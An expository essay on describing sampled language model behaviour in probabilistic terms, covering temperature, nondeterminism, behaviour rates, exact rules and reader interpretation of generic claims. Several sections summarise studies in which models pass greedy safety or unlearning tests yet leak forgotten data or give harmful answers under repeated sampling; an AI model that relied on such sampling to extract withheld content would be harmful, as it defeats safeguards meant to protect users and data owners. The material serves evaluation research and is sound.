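# Describing the behaviour of sampled language models in probabilistic terms

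## What is there to describe when a language model is sampled?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They normally produce an answer by drawing tokens at random, one after another, according to these probabilities, so the same question sent twice may get two different answers. Often the answers differ only in wording, but sometimes only one contains a warning, or one complies with a request and the other refuses.

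For each prompt (the text that a user sends), there is a probability distribution over the model's answers, and any description of the model's behaviour describes that distribution or some feature of it. Descriptions of models often omit this, stating that a model "refuses such requests" or "recommends seeing a doctor" as if there were only one answer to report. A description can be an unqualified statement like these, an exact rule, a figure for how often something happens, a set of such figures for different circumstances, or a short program that returns a probability. Comparing these forms requires being fairly exact about the distribution they all describe.

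### From token probabilities to whole outputs

At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and a temperature $T$,

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how widely the probability spreads across tokens. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the top token has probability 0.67 at $T=1$, 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and 0.51 at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. "Temperature zero" usually means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Two other common parameters, top_k and top_p, discard the less likely tokens before the draw. Together these parameters make up the decoding setting,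 and changing it changes the model's distribution over answers.

After each draw the software appends the token to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. One complete output, from one prompt under stated settings, is a sample. The probability of getting exactly the output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ from the prompt $x$ is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

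$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The full set of these probabilities, one for every possible output, is the output distribution. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat this distribution as what should be evaluated, but point out that a vocabulary of size $|V|$ allows $|V|^m$ outputs of length $m$. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, that comes to $10^{500}$. That is too many to list, so in practice we learn about the distribution by sampling from it.

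Almost any particular long answer is also very improbable. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and each had a probability of 0.95 given the tokens before it. Such text is rather predictable, but the whole answer still had a probability of only $0.95^{200}$, about one in 30,000.

### What stays random at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes nearly all of this variation, since in exact arithmetic one prompt would give one text. But computers round their sums, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits. When two tokens are almost tied for most probable, those digits determine which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ too.

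*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes changes in the order of addition between runs to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, which no user controls. For ordinary use of language models, the post rejects the common explanation that the parallel cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order.

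The company's engineers drew 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero from a large model in Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. They got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers swapped in routines whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. An operator can therefore remove this leftover randomness by accepting slower generation. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions of the fix.

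In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) measured how consistently models repeat an answer at temperature zero, because their method for finding the passages behind an answer relies on getting the same answer again. They took 500 question-and-document pairs from each of three collections and ran every pair 50 times on gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o and gemini-2-flash, all older models by now. For each pair, they calculated the share of the 50 answers that exactly matched the most common one. The averages ranged from 93% to 99%, and rose to between 97% and 99.8% when a language model grouped the answers by meaning instead.

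Lin and colleagues summarise this as the same answer more than 99% of the time, which is a slight overstatement because their nine averages have a mean of 98.8%. The model that judged whether answers had the same meaning also had an error rate of around 6% in their separate test on sentence pairs, so the last digit is unreliable. But the general finding looks sound for this sort of task, where a document contains the answer and the answer is usually short. It may not extend to long free text. On the same string measure, the Feynman biographies would score 0.078. Thinking Machines counted different texts, not different meanings, so its figures don't show how often the 80 versions disagreed about anything of substance.

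*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examines the token probabilities behind the generated text in four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Fu and colleagues infer that the effect also reaches text generated above temperature zero. If so, the output distribution shifts slightly with the load on the server, though this probably adds little variation when a model is already drawing tokens at random.

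Users of many current models can no longer choose greedy decoding, because the makers have withdrawn the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter, and any request for token probabilities, whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra cannot run with reasoning off, so its users can neither choose greedy decoding nor see the probabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that setting a temperature can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic had already made any non-default value an error on Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only value a developer may set. Google ignores the parameter from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward and plans to reject it in later models. Some services accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random draws, but Google Cloud's *Content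 generation parameters* page promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response.

These restrictions affect published results. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, includes reasoning models that do not accept temperature zero. The paper reports their results under temperature zero, with an asterisk to show that they were run without that setting. A reader who misses the asterisk will take a sampled result for a greedy one.

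### From outputs to behaviours

Hardly anyone cares about the probability of one exact text. The interesting question is whether the answer has some property: whether it refuses, gives the right figure, or tells the user to see a doctor. A behaviour label is a verdict of this kind on an output, usually yes or no. A person can give it, or a program, or a judge model, meaning a second language model that classifies the output and makes mistakes of its own. Write $h(y)=1$ for yes and $h(y)=0$ for no. The per-prompt rate is then the probability that a sample for one fixed prompt gets a yes:

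$$p(x) = \sum_{y \,:\, h(y)=1} \pi(y \mid x).$$

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, apply the same kind of sum to meanings. Given the text "Paris is the capital of", the probability that a model answers France is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express that answer.

Token probabilities do not reveal the probability of a behaviour because that probability is a sum over texts. Suppose a developer can see every token probability at the start of an answer about ibuprofen, and "doctor" has a probability of 0.01 as the first word. The developer learns almost nothing from this about how likely the answer is to advise seeing a doctor. The advice may come in the last sentence, or mention a GP, or take the form "if the pain lasts more than a few days, get it looked at". The word may also appear in an answer that gives no such advice ("your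 doctor may have prescribed it for"). Each of these texts has its own product of token probabilities, and $p(x)$ is the sum of the products for all the texts that count as the behaviour. With a forced one-word answer, the sum has only a handful of terms, and a developer who has the probabilities can calculate it. With free text, there are too many terms to add up.

Sampling can estimate the rate without computing the sum. Scholten and colleagues draw $n$ outputs for a prompt, label each one, and treat each label as a coin toss that comes up yes with probability $p(x)$. The share of yes labels estimates the rate, and a confidence interval shows how far off the estimate may be. A single greedy output gets one label, yes or no, so it cannot show that the rate under sampling is, for example, 0.40.

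A per-prompt rate describes the model, not the world, though the two are easy to confuse. Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model asked to predict the next toss does best by answering "heads" in every sample, a rate of 100%. Answering "heads" in 60% of samples would match the coin's rate but predict the tosses less accurately. Similarly, if a model recommends a doctor in 40% of its answers to a question, that doesn't mean it estimates a 40% chance that the patient needs one.

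### An invented example

The following example and all its numbers are invented. People ask a model about medicines, and the behaviour is advising the user to see a doctor, which an answer may or may not do. The prompts come in three kinds. In kind A, the user describes symptoms and asks what to take. In kind B, the user asks whether two medicines can be taken together. In kind C, the user asks for a general fact, such as how aspirin works.

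| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Per-prompt rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.95 |
| B | 30% | 0.40 |
| C | 20% | 0.05 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, every prompt within a kind has the same rate, which real prompts would not. The shares of traffic are the prompt distribution, that is, how likely each sort of prompt is to arrive. The aggregate rate is the average of the per-prompt rates over that distribution:

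$$0.50 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.605.$$

So 60.5% of answers contain the advice, although no single prompt has a rate anywhere near 60.5%.

Chance enters this figure twice, first in which prompt arrives and then in which sample the model produces for it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the two parts names, data variance for the prompts and prediction variance for the samples, and the total variance is their sum. For a yes-or-no label,

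$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x[\,p(x)\,]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,]}_{\text{prediction}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the aggregate rate. In the medicines example the numbers are $0.239 = 0.134 + 0.105$. A bit more than half of the variation comes from the mix of questions, and the rest from the model's own draws. Most of the second part belongs to kind B, where the model is least predictable.

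*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports on eight responses per prompt for 200 prompts from each of four models, and notes that more responses per prompt reduce only the variation from generation. With the invented numbers, the estimate of the aggregate rate from 200 randomly chosen prompts has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points with one response per prompt and 2.7 with eight. An unlimited number of responses would bring it only to 2.6, so reducing it further requires more prompts.

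Here is the same model described in five forms. The rate and the conditional rates assume the traffic and settings above, which a real claim would have to state. The last two forms contain the same three numbers. They would differ in use if the conditions overlapped or depended on one another, which code can express more easily than a list.

| Form | The medicines model in one line |
|---|---|
| Prose | "The model tells people who ask about medicines to see a doctor." |
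| Rule | If the prompt is of kind A, the answer includes the advice; otherwise it does not. |
| Rate | 60.5% of samples include the advice. |
| Conditional rates | The advice appears in 95% of samples for kind A, 40% for kind B and 5% for kind C. |
| Program | `def p_advice(kind): return {"A": 0.95, "B": 0.40, "C": 0.05}[kind]` |

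## What do exact rules and ordinary code get wrong about a sampled model?

An exact rule assigns one behaviour to each input. In ordinary code, the rule for the medicines model is `def gives_advice(kind): return kind == "A"`, which always returns the same value for the same input. It cannot represent the 5% of answers to kind A (symptoms) that leave out the advice to see a doctor, or the 40% of answers to kind B (combining medicines) that include it.

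People still have reason to want such rules. A rule is short, and an operator who believes it knows what to change.

### Rules for retrieval systems

In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. When the answer is bad, the operator will want to know which documents led to it. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) proposes if-then rules for this purpose. In one example, if the system retrieves a Times Higher Education ranking article, the model ranks Oxford first. The paper defines a rule-based explanation as a set of conditions on the input such that the model always generates the target output when all of them are met.

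To make this precise, they split the prompt into a set of sources $s$ and everything else, $c$, such as the question and the instructions. $M(t,c)$ is the model's answer when the prompt contains only the sources in $t$. The user supplies a function $O$ that returns 1 if an answer has the property of interest, which makes it a behaviour label. A retention rule for a group of sources $s'$ then requires

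$$\text{for every } t \subseteq s:\quad s' \subseteq t \;\Rightarrow\; O(M(t,c)) = 1.$$

Under this rule, the answer has the property whenever the prompt keeps all of $s'$, whatever other sources it contains. Under an omission rule, the answer has the property for every set of sources $t$ that contains nothing from $s'$. The notation $M(t,c)$ assumes that there is one answer for each set of sources. But a sampled model's answer is a random draw, so $O(M(t,c)) = 1$ may be true on one run and false on the next.

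With $n$ sources there are $2^n$ combinations to try. The search for retention rules starts with all the sources in the prompt and works down to smaller sets. If a combination fails, the search can skip all its subsets, because a rule for any of them would also have to cover the failed combination. In an example from Rorseth and colleagues with five documents about long COVID, the search finds that whenever D2 and D4 are both present, the answer contradicts the clinical evidence on pulmonary rehabilitation. This rule covers eight combinations, since each of the other three documents may be present or absent.

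They counted the search's calls to OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on 50 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each need facts from two documents. With ten sources per question, finding all the retention rules took about 500 calls and finding all the omission rules about 250, out of a possible 1,024. Every model in their experiments ran at temperature 1.0, and in this one the search called the model once for each combination of sources it visited. A rule covering eight combinations therefore rested on only eight answers.

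### How a false rule survives testing

Suppose that for one fixed prompt a rule fails with probability $p$. If the samples are independent, a tester who draws $k$ of them sees no exception with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

A rule that is wrong in one answer out of ten ($p = 0.1$) will pass a test of five independent samples ($k = 5$) with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$.

| Rule fails in | Passes 1 sample | Passes 5 | Passes 10 | Passes 100 |
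|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of answers | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 10% of answers | 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% of answers | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

A search adds to the problem because it tests many candidate rules and reports the ones that pass. If 100 candidates each fail in a tenth of answers, about 59 of them would pass a check on five samples each, and nothing in the output would distinguish them from rules that always hold.

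Randomness can also make a search reject good rules. In the long COVID example, suppose each of the rule's eight combinations produces the bad answer 95% of the time (an invented figure). With one call per combination, the rule passes all eight with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. About two times in three, the operator would read that the two documents always cause the bad answer. The rest of the time, the search would reject the rule and perhaps return a narrower one. Broader rules are more likely to be rejected. With ten sources, a rule about a single source covers 512 combinations, and even if each one behaved as expected 99% of the time, the rule would pass less than 1% of searches. If the first call, which includes all the sources, fails, the search for retention rules ends without finding any.

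The rule for the medicines model would do little better. If we draw one sample for each of the three kinds of prompt, all three match the rule 54% of the time, even though the rule is wrong about two in five answers to kind B. With five samples of each kind, at least one would contradict the rule 95% of the time.

Rorseth and colleagues tested repeated sampling in a second experiment. They gave each of 50 questions five sources, two needed to answer it and three distractors, and drew up to ten answers per combination of sources from GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They counted a combination as giving the correct answer if at least half of its samples did. Then they compared the rules they found with the rules that HotpotQA's labels imply. Agreement barely changed between one sample and ten, so they conclude that the models are consistent enough, at least on questions like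 these, to support exact rules.

I think they are partly right. If many combinations had been close to an even split, majority votes over ten answers should have produced noticeably different rules from single answers, so the flat results suggest that most were not. But the comparison is with the benchmark's labels, and doesn't measure how often a rule fails on a fresh sample. The vote also changes what a rule means, from "always" to "at least half the time". For example, the claim that the medicines model never gives the advice for kind B is false, because the model gives it in 40% of answers. If a tester rejects the claim at the first exception, its chance of passing falls from 60% with one sample to 0.6% with ten. Under a majority vote, more sampling makes the false claim more likely to pass, raising its chance from 60% to 83%.

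Much of the variation that Rorseth and colleagues did see came from cases where a necessary document was missing. The models had instructions to answer "N/A" in these cases, but often guessed from what they had learned in training, and the guesses differed between samples. Omission rules are about exactly these cases. Rorseth and colleagues accept only rules with 100% confidence, meaning that the outcome follows in every case that meets the conditions. In their conclusion, they suggest relaxing this to a minimum confidence, as the earlier method Anchors does, to capture the models' randomness.

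### How much a single answer leaves out

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

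A deterministic description gives probability 1 to a single output $y$. If the true probability of that output is $p(y)$, it contributes $1-p(y)$ to the sum. The description gives probability 0 to all the other outputs, and their true probabilities add up to another $1-p(y)$. Half the total is

$$1 - p(y).$$

For whole texts, the distance is nearly always close to 1. The 200-token answer in the earlier calculation had a probability of about one in 30,000, so a description that names it as the model's answer has a distance of 0.99997. The distance was still about 0.92 for the Feynman biographies generated at temperature zero, where the most common text made up 78 of 1,000 runs.

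Rules usually concern labels, not whole texts, so the fairer test is on labels. The distance for a yes-or-no label is the probability of the label that the rule did not name. For the medicines rule, that is 0.05 for kind A, 0.40 for kind B and 0.05 for kind C. Weighted by traffic, the average is

$$0.50 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.155.$$

The rule is wrong in 15.5% of samples, and kind B accounts for 12 of those 15.5 percentage points. No other exact rule based on the kind of prompt does better, because this one already gives the more likely label for each kind. The errors also don't cancel out. The rule implies that 50% of answers contain the advice, but 60.5% do.

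Someone who knew all three rates and had to guess yes or no for each answer would make the same guesses as the rule and be wrong just as often. But that person would also know which guesses are risky. Log loss takes this knowledge into account, while an error count does not. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a description gave to what happened, averaged over samples, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.05 for an outcome given a probability of 0.95, and 3.0 for one given a probability of 0.05. An exact rule gives exceptions a probability of zero, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single exception makes the rule's average loss infinite. In the medicines example, there is an 81% chance of at least one exception in the first ten samples.

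| Description of the medicines model | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | infinite |
| "60.5% of samples include the advice" | 0.67 |
| The exact rule, with the note that it holds in 84.5% of samples | 0.43 |
| The three conditional rates | 0.34 |

An infinite loss is too harsh for a rule that is right most of the time. Log loss also can't distinguish this rule from a much worse one, since both score infinity. Attaching a single probability to the rule fixes most of the problem, and the revised rule is clearly better than the overall rate alone. So dividing the prompts into kinds was useful, and the infinite loss came from the word "always".

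### Models that look clean under greedy decoding

Researchers often use a greedy output as a deterministic description of a model without calling it one. They run the model once per prompt at temperature zero, label the answer, and treat the label as the model's behaviour. This is common in tests of unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer reveals certain information, such as private data or the contents of a book.

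Scholten and colleagues compared greedy answers with up to 1,024 samples per prompt. One of their models was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Judged by its greedy answers, the model appeared to have lost the knowledge. But when they sampled its answers, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound overstates the rate only slightly, because with 1,024 samples, a bound of 10% corresponds to leaks in about 8% of them.

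They found a similar gap for toxicity when they gave three chat models 100 harmful requests. Greedy answers generally made the models look robust. For the individual requests whose samples they plotted, the sampled answers were on average more toxic than the greedy answer on every model.

Some of their results favour the greedy test. On TOFU, a benchmark that asks models to forget invented authors, they scored answers by word overlap with the correct one. For two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the average score across samples matched the greedy score, though greedy decoding did not show the spread around that average. The models tested (Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7b-1.5, Mistral-7b-v0.3 and the altered Llama 2) were also small and are now old, dating from 2023 or 2024.

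Later tests have mostly confirmed the gap, with some complications. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew 200 samples per question from models that had undergone unlearning, and estimated how much the most revealing of $k$ answers gives away. They suggest that greedy decoding misses so much because the first token of a secret may be slightly less likely than some harmless alternative, so greedy decoding never picks it. Sampling sometimes does, and the model then assigns very high probability to the rest of the secret.

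In one example from news articles, bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, was renumbered 669. After unlearning with NPO (negative preference optimisation, a standard method), the model's greedy answer was gibberish about debris, but the worst of 64 samples began with "669". The worst of 64 samples from a model retrained from scratch without the articles also gave the number, so at least some apparent leaks must be lucky guesses.

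On TOFU, with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, the leakage score for NPO rose from 0.206 with one sample to 0.745 with the worst of 128. The score for the retrained model, which had never seen the invented authors to be forgotten, rose from 0.169 to 0.622. Most of the rise for NPO therefore doesn't come from failed unlearning, though its score at 128 samples is still about 0.12 higher than the retrained model's. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set top_p to 0.2, which restricts each draw to the few most likely tokens, leakage barely changed with more samples. Under that setting, greedy decoding gave a nearly accurate measure of leakage, even at temperature 1.0.

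They report that greedy decoding and sampling put the unlearning methods in almost the same order. The order can still depend on the number of samples. The method LoUK leaked less than the method BLUR-NPO on a single sample (0.049 against 0.109), but more on the worst of 128 samples (0.602 against 0.552).

The contrast is starker for harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 such requests to five models, without trying to trick them. For each request, they took one greedy answer and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0, and they counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

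| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column includes a request even if the model refused it 9,999 times out of 10,000, and the greedy refusal describes such a model very well most of the time. The count is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in that column even if every answer were harmless. The figure for Olmo gives some reassurance, because even if every harmful answer attributed to Olmo were a mistake, the judge would be wrong about only one answer in 50,000. That error rate is far too low to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge does worse on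 Llama's answers. The greedy column doesn't separate Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, which tie at 1.6%, and Angell and colleagues find that which of them looks safer changes with the number of samples.

### When the greedy output is good enough

If a company runs its system greedily, its users see only greedy outputs, so a greedy test describes the system's behaviour, provided that the system gives the same answer each time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bitwise determinism, where repeated runs give identical text, from semantic stability, where the meaning or the outcome of the task stays the same. A rule about behaviour needs only semantic stability. The repeated runs at temperature zero in the previous section suggest that short answers taken from a document mostly have it. Other tasks may not, since the paper cites work in which accuracy varied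 by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. The paper also notes that determinism has a drawback for safety, because once an attacker finds a prompt that works, it works every time.

The defence also covers fewer systems than it might seem to. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) says that deployed agents, meaning models that take actions through software tools, "almost never run greedy". Its evidence is research on which decoding settings work best, not a count of real systems, but the makers' withdrawal of the temperature setting also suggests that greedy decoding is rare. The paper's experiment used 72 prompts and four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. On prompts where all four behaved safely under greedy decoding, the best-scoring model, Llama-3.1-70B, had an average safety score of 0.88 out of 1.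 The score comes from a search that deliberately follows the branches most likely to go wrong, so it doesn't mean that 12% of ordinary runs would be unsafe, but it does show that unsafe runs were possible on prompts that had passed the greedy test.

An operator can also change the system so that the exact rule is closer to true. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), the software begins a greedy answer. If the opening looks like a refusal, the software finishes and returns that answer. Otherwise it starts again and samples normally. Averaged over seven models, this raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals at temperature 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added 2% to 4% to the usual response time for other prompts. Scholten and colleagues tried to get a similar effect through training by penalising variety in answers about material the model was meant to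 forget. Reisizadeh and colleagues later added that penalty to NPO and found that the combination leaked slightly more than NPO alone at temperature 1.0.

The greedy output of a system that samples need not show its most likely behaviour. People usually defend reporting the greedy output by saying that it does, and that naming the most likely behaviour is short and often enough. Suppose that, for a question of kind B, the medicines model starts with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Generally" 30% and "Those" 30%. It always recommends a doctor after "Yes" and never after the other two. Greedy decoding picks "Yes" and so gives the advice on every run, although 60% of samples leave it out. Finding the most likely behaviour takes several samples, and a tester who has drawn them can also report the rate.

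In practice, the greedy label is usually right about refusals. Howard and colleagues ran 2,650 prompts through seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, taking ten samples at each of three temperatures. When the greedy answer was a refusal, between 84% and 98% of samples were also refusals even at temperature 2.0, which is far above normal use, depending on the model and the set of prompts. When the greedy answer was a harmless non-refusal, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples were harmful. A panel of three judge models labelled the answers, and it agreed with the human majority on 45 of the 50 answers that people also labelled. It wrongly counted the other five as refusals, so the true share of samples that stayed refusals may be somewhat lower.

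The exceptions seem to be spread unevenly over the prompts. At temperature 1.0, about 5.5% of samples from Qwen2.5-7B failed to keep the greedy refusal. If every refused prompt had that same failure rate, 43% of them would have produced at least one failure in ten samples, but only 17% produced a clear non-refusal. Some of the 5.5% may have been garbled text, which Howard and colleagues left out of the 17%, but that should be rare at this temperature. More likely, the model refuses most of these prompts almost every time and refuses a minority less consistently. A rule that it refuses them all therefore describes the majority very well and the rest poorly, and one greedy answer per prompt can't show which prompts belong to which group.

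Whether this is good enough depends on what the description is for. A user who wants to know what sort of answer to expect loses little by relying on the most likely one, but the company that runs the model has to deal with the exceptions. If the medicines model received a million questions a day, 500,000 would describe symptoms. Under the exact rule, every answer to those questions would advise seeing a doctor, but at a rate of 95%, about 25,000 would not.

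## What do readers take a flat prose claim to mean?

Most descriptions of language models are plain sentences, such as "the model tells people who ask about medicines to see a doctor". The sentence allows exceptions because it has no word like "always" to show how much or how often. Linguists call such sentences generics. In this invented example, 60.5% of the model's answers contain the advice, but a reader who has only the sentence must guess the figure.

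### What makes a generic true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* uses ravens to show that a generic claim doesn't state a quantity. If someone asks how many ravens are black, "all of them" or "most of them" is an answer, but "ravens are black" isn't.

The share of cases doesn't determine whether a generic is true either. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true, although less than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, although most books are. People accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays eggs is female.

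These judgements vary more than the textbook examples suggest. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* cites an experiment in which adults accepted sentences like "tigers have stripes" 96% of the time, "ducks lay eggs" 85% and "sharks attack people" 77%. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports a survey in which people agreed with some of the standard examples less than the literature had assumed.

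One explanation is that the same wording can express several different claims. *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* (Stegenga, 2024) distinguishes five, each a condition on a probability. The table applies them to the medicines sentence and adds a second invented model, which gives the advice in 30% of its answers.

| Reading | Condition | Is it true of the medicines model? |
|---|---|---|
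| Universal | The rate is 1 | No |
| Absolute | The rate is above some bar of at least one half | Yes if the bar is 0.5, no if it is 0.7 |
| Relative | The rate is higher than in a comparison group | Yes, compared with the second model |
| Unique capacity | Only this group does it | No |
| Capacity | The rate is above 0 | Yes |

Stegenga argues that listeners work out the intended reading from context and shared knowledge, and that they misunderstand when they pick a stronger reading than the speaker meant. This could easily happen with reports on language models. A tester who has just compared two models may write "model A refuses medical questions" and mean that it refuses more of them than model B. Someone who reads the sentence without the comparison will probably take it to mean that model A refuses most medical questions.

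### How much readers infer

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, proposed that people need little evidence to call a generic true but draw strong conclusions from it, and their four experiments supported this. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment, in which participants read about invented animals so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. One group read generics such as "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Another group read that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the animals had some property and judged the corresponding generic true or false.

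The first group's estimates averaged about 95%. In the second group, the average percentage at which people said "true" was about 70%, and they accepted some generics at 10%. Because the 70% is an average, it overstates the lowest share that people will accept. A participant who said "true" at every level would score 50%. One who said "true" at 50%, 70% and 90% and "false" below that would score 70%, so the typical cut-off was probably nearer to half.

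Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults and added a 100% level, which the original lacked. The averages for the two tasks again differed widely, by about two standard deviations. In a second study, with 213 adults, they found gaps of similar size for invented animals and invented groups of people. In a separate check without generics, participants expected groups of people to be more varied than animal species. But after reading a generic, participants inferred about the same prevalence for both.

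Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, object to the scoring. They asked people directly for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true. The gap between this minimum and the percentage that people inferred was no longer significant for generics about plain properties, such as red feathers, but it remained significant for dangerous properties, such as deadly red feathers. People also set a higher minimum for generics than for "most".

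The evidence is stronger on what readers infer from a flat claim than on how little support writers need to make one. In all these studies, readers infer that the claim holds for a large share of cases, but the share people require before accepting it depends on how the experimenter asks. Someone who writes up a test of a model is arguably closer to the participants in Cimpian and colleagues' second group, because the writer has a measured rate and must accept or reject a sentence.

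These experiments used claims about feathers, fur and the habits of imaginary islanders, not AI systems, and readers may have different expectations of software. People read generics about varied groups as strongly as generics about uniform ones, which is some reason to expect them to read generics about models just as strongly, but a direct test would be better.

### A listener who doesn't know the threshold

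Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The Language of Generalization*, offer a mathematical account of why the same form of words can suggest 95% in one case and 1% in another. Let $p$ be the prevalence of a property, which for a language model would be the rate of a behaviour. "Most" has a fixed threshold, since "most dogs bark" is true if $p > 0.5$. A generic is true if $p > \theta$, where the threshold $\theta$ is uncertain. The listener starts with a prior $P(p)$, meaning a probability for each possible prevalence before hearing the sentence. Hearing it rules out every combination in which $p$ is not above $\theta$:

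$$L(p,\theta \mid \text{generic}) \propto \mathbf{1}[p > \theta]\; P(\theta)\; P(p).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[p > \theta]$ is 1 if $p$ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Tessler and Goodman treat all thresholds as equally likely. If $\theta$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it lies below a given $p$ is just $p$, so adding up over the thresholds gives

$$L(p \mid \text{generic}) = \frac{p\,P(p)}{m}, \qquad m = \text{the average of } p \text{ under the prior}.$$

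The listener multiplies the prior probability of each prevalence by the prevalence itself, and rescales so that the results sum to 1. If every prevalence was equally likely beforehand, the average estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. That is well short of 95%, so the prior has to account for the difference. People expect either nearly all members of a species or none of them to have purple feathers, so once they learn that the share isn't zero, they infer that it is close to one.

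Suppose a reader thinks that a chat model either nearly always or never tells people who ask about medicines to see a doctor, with a small chance of something in between. The reader then hears that the model gives this advice.

| Rate of the behaviour | Prior | Prior × rate | After the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

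The third column sums to 0.46, which is the prior average $m$. After reading the sentence, the reader's average estimate is 0.87, while the true rate is 0.605.

A specialist who thinks leaks are rare in any model might hear the sentence "the model leaks private data". Before hearing it, the specialist gives a 90% chance to a leak rate of zero, 6% to a rate of 0.01 and 4% to a rate of 0.05. By the same calculation, the specialist's average estimate after hearing the sentence is about 0.04, compared with 0.87 in the previous example, even though the two sentences have the same grammatical form.

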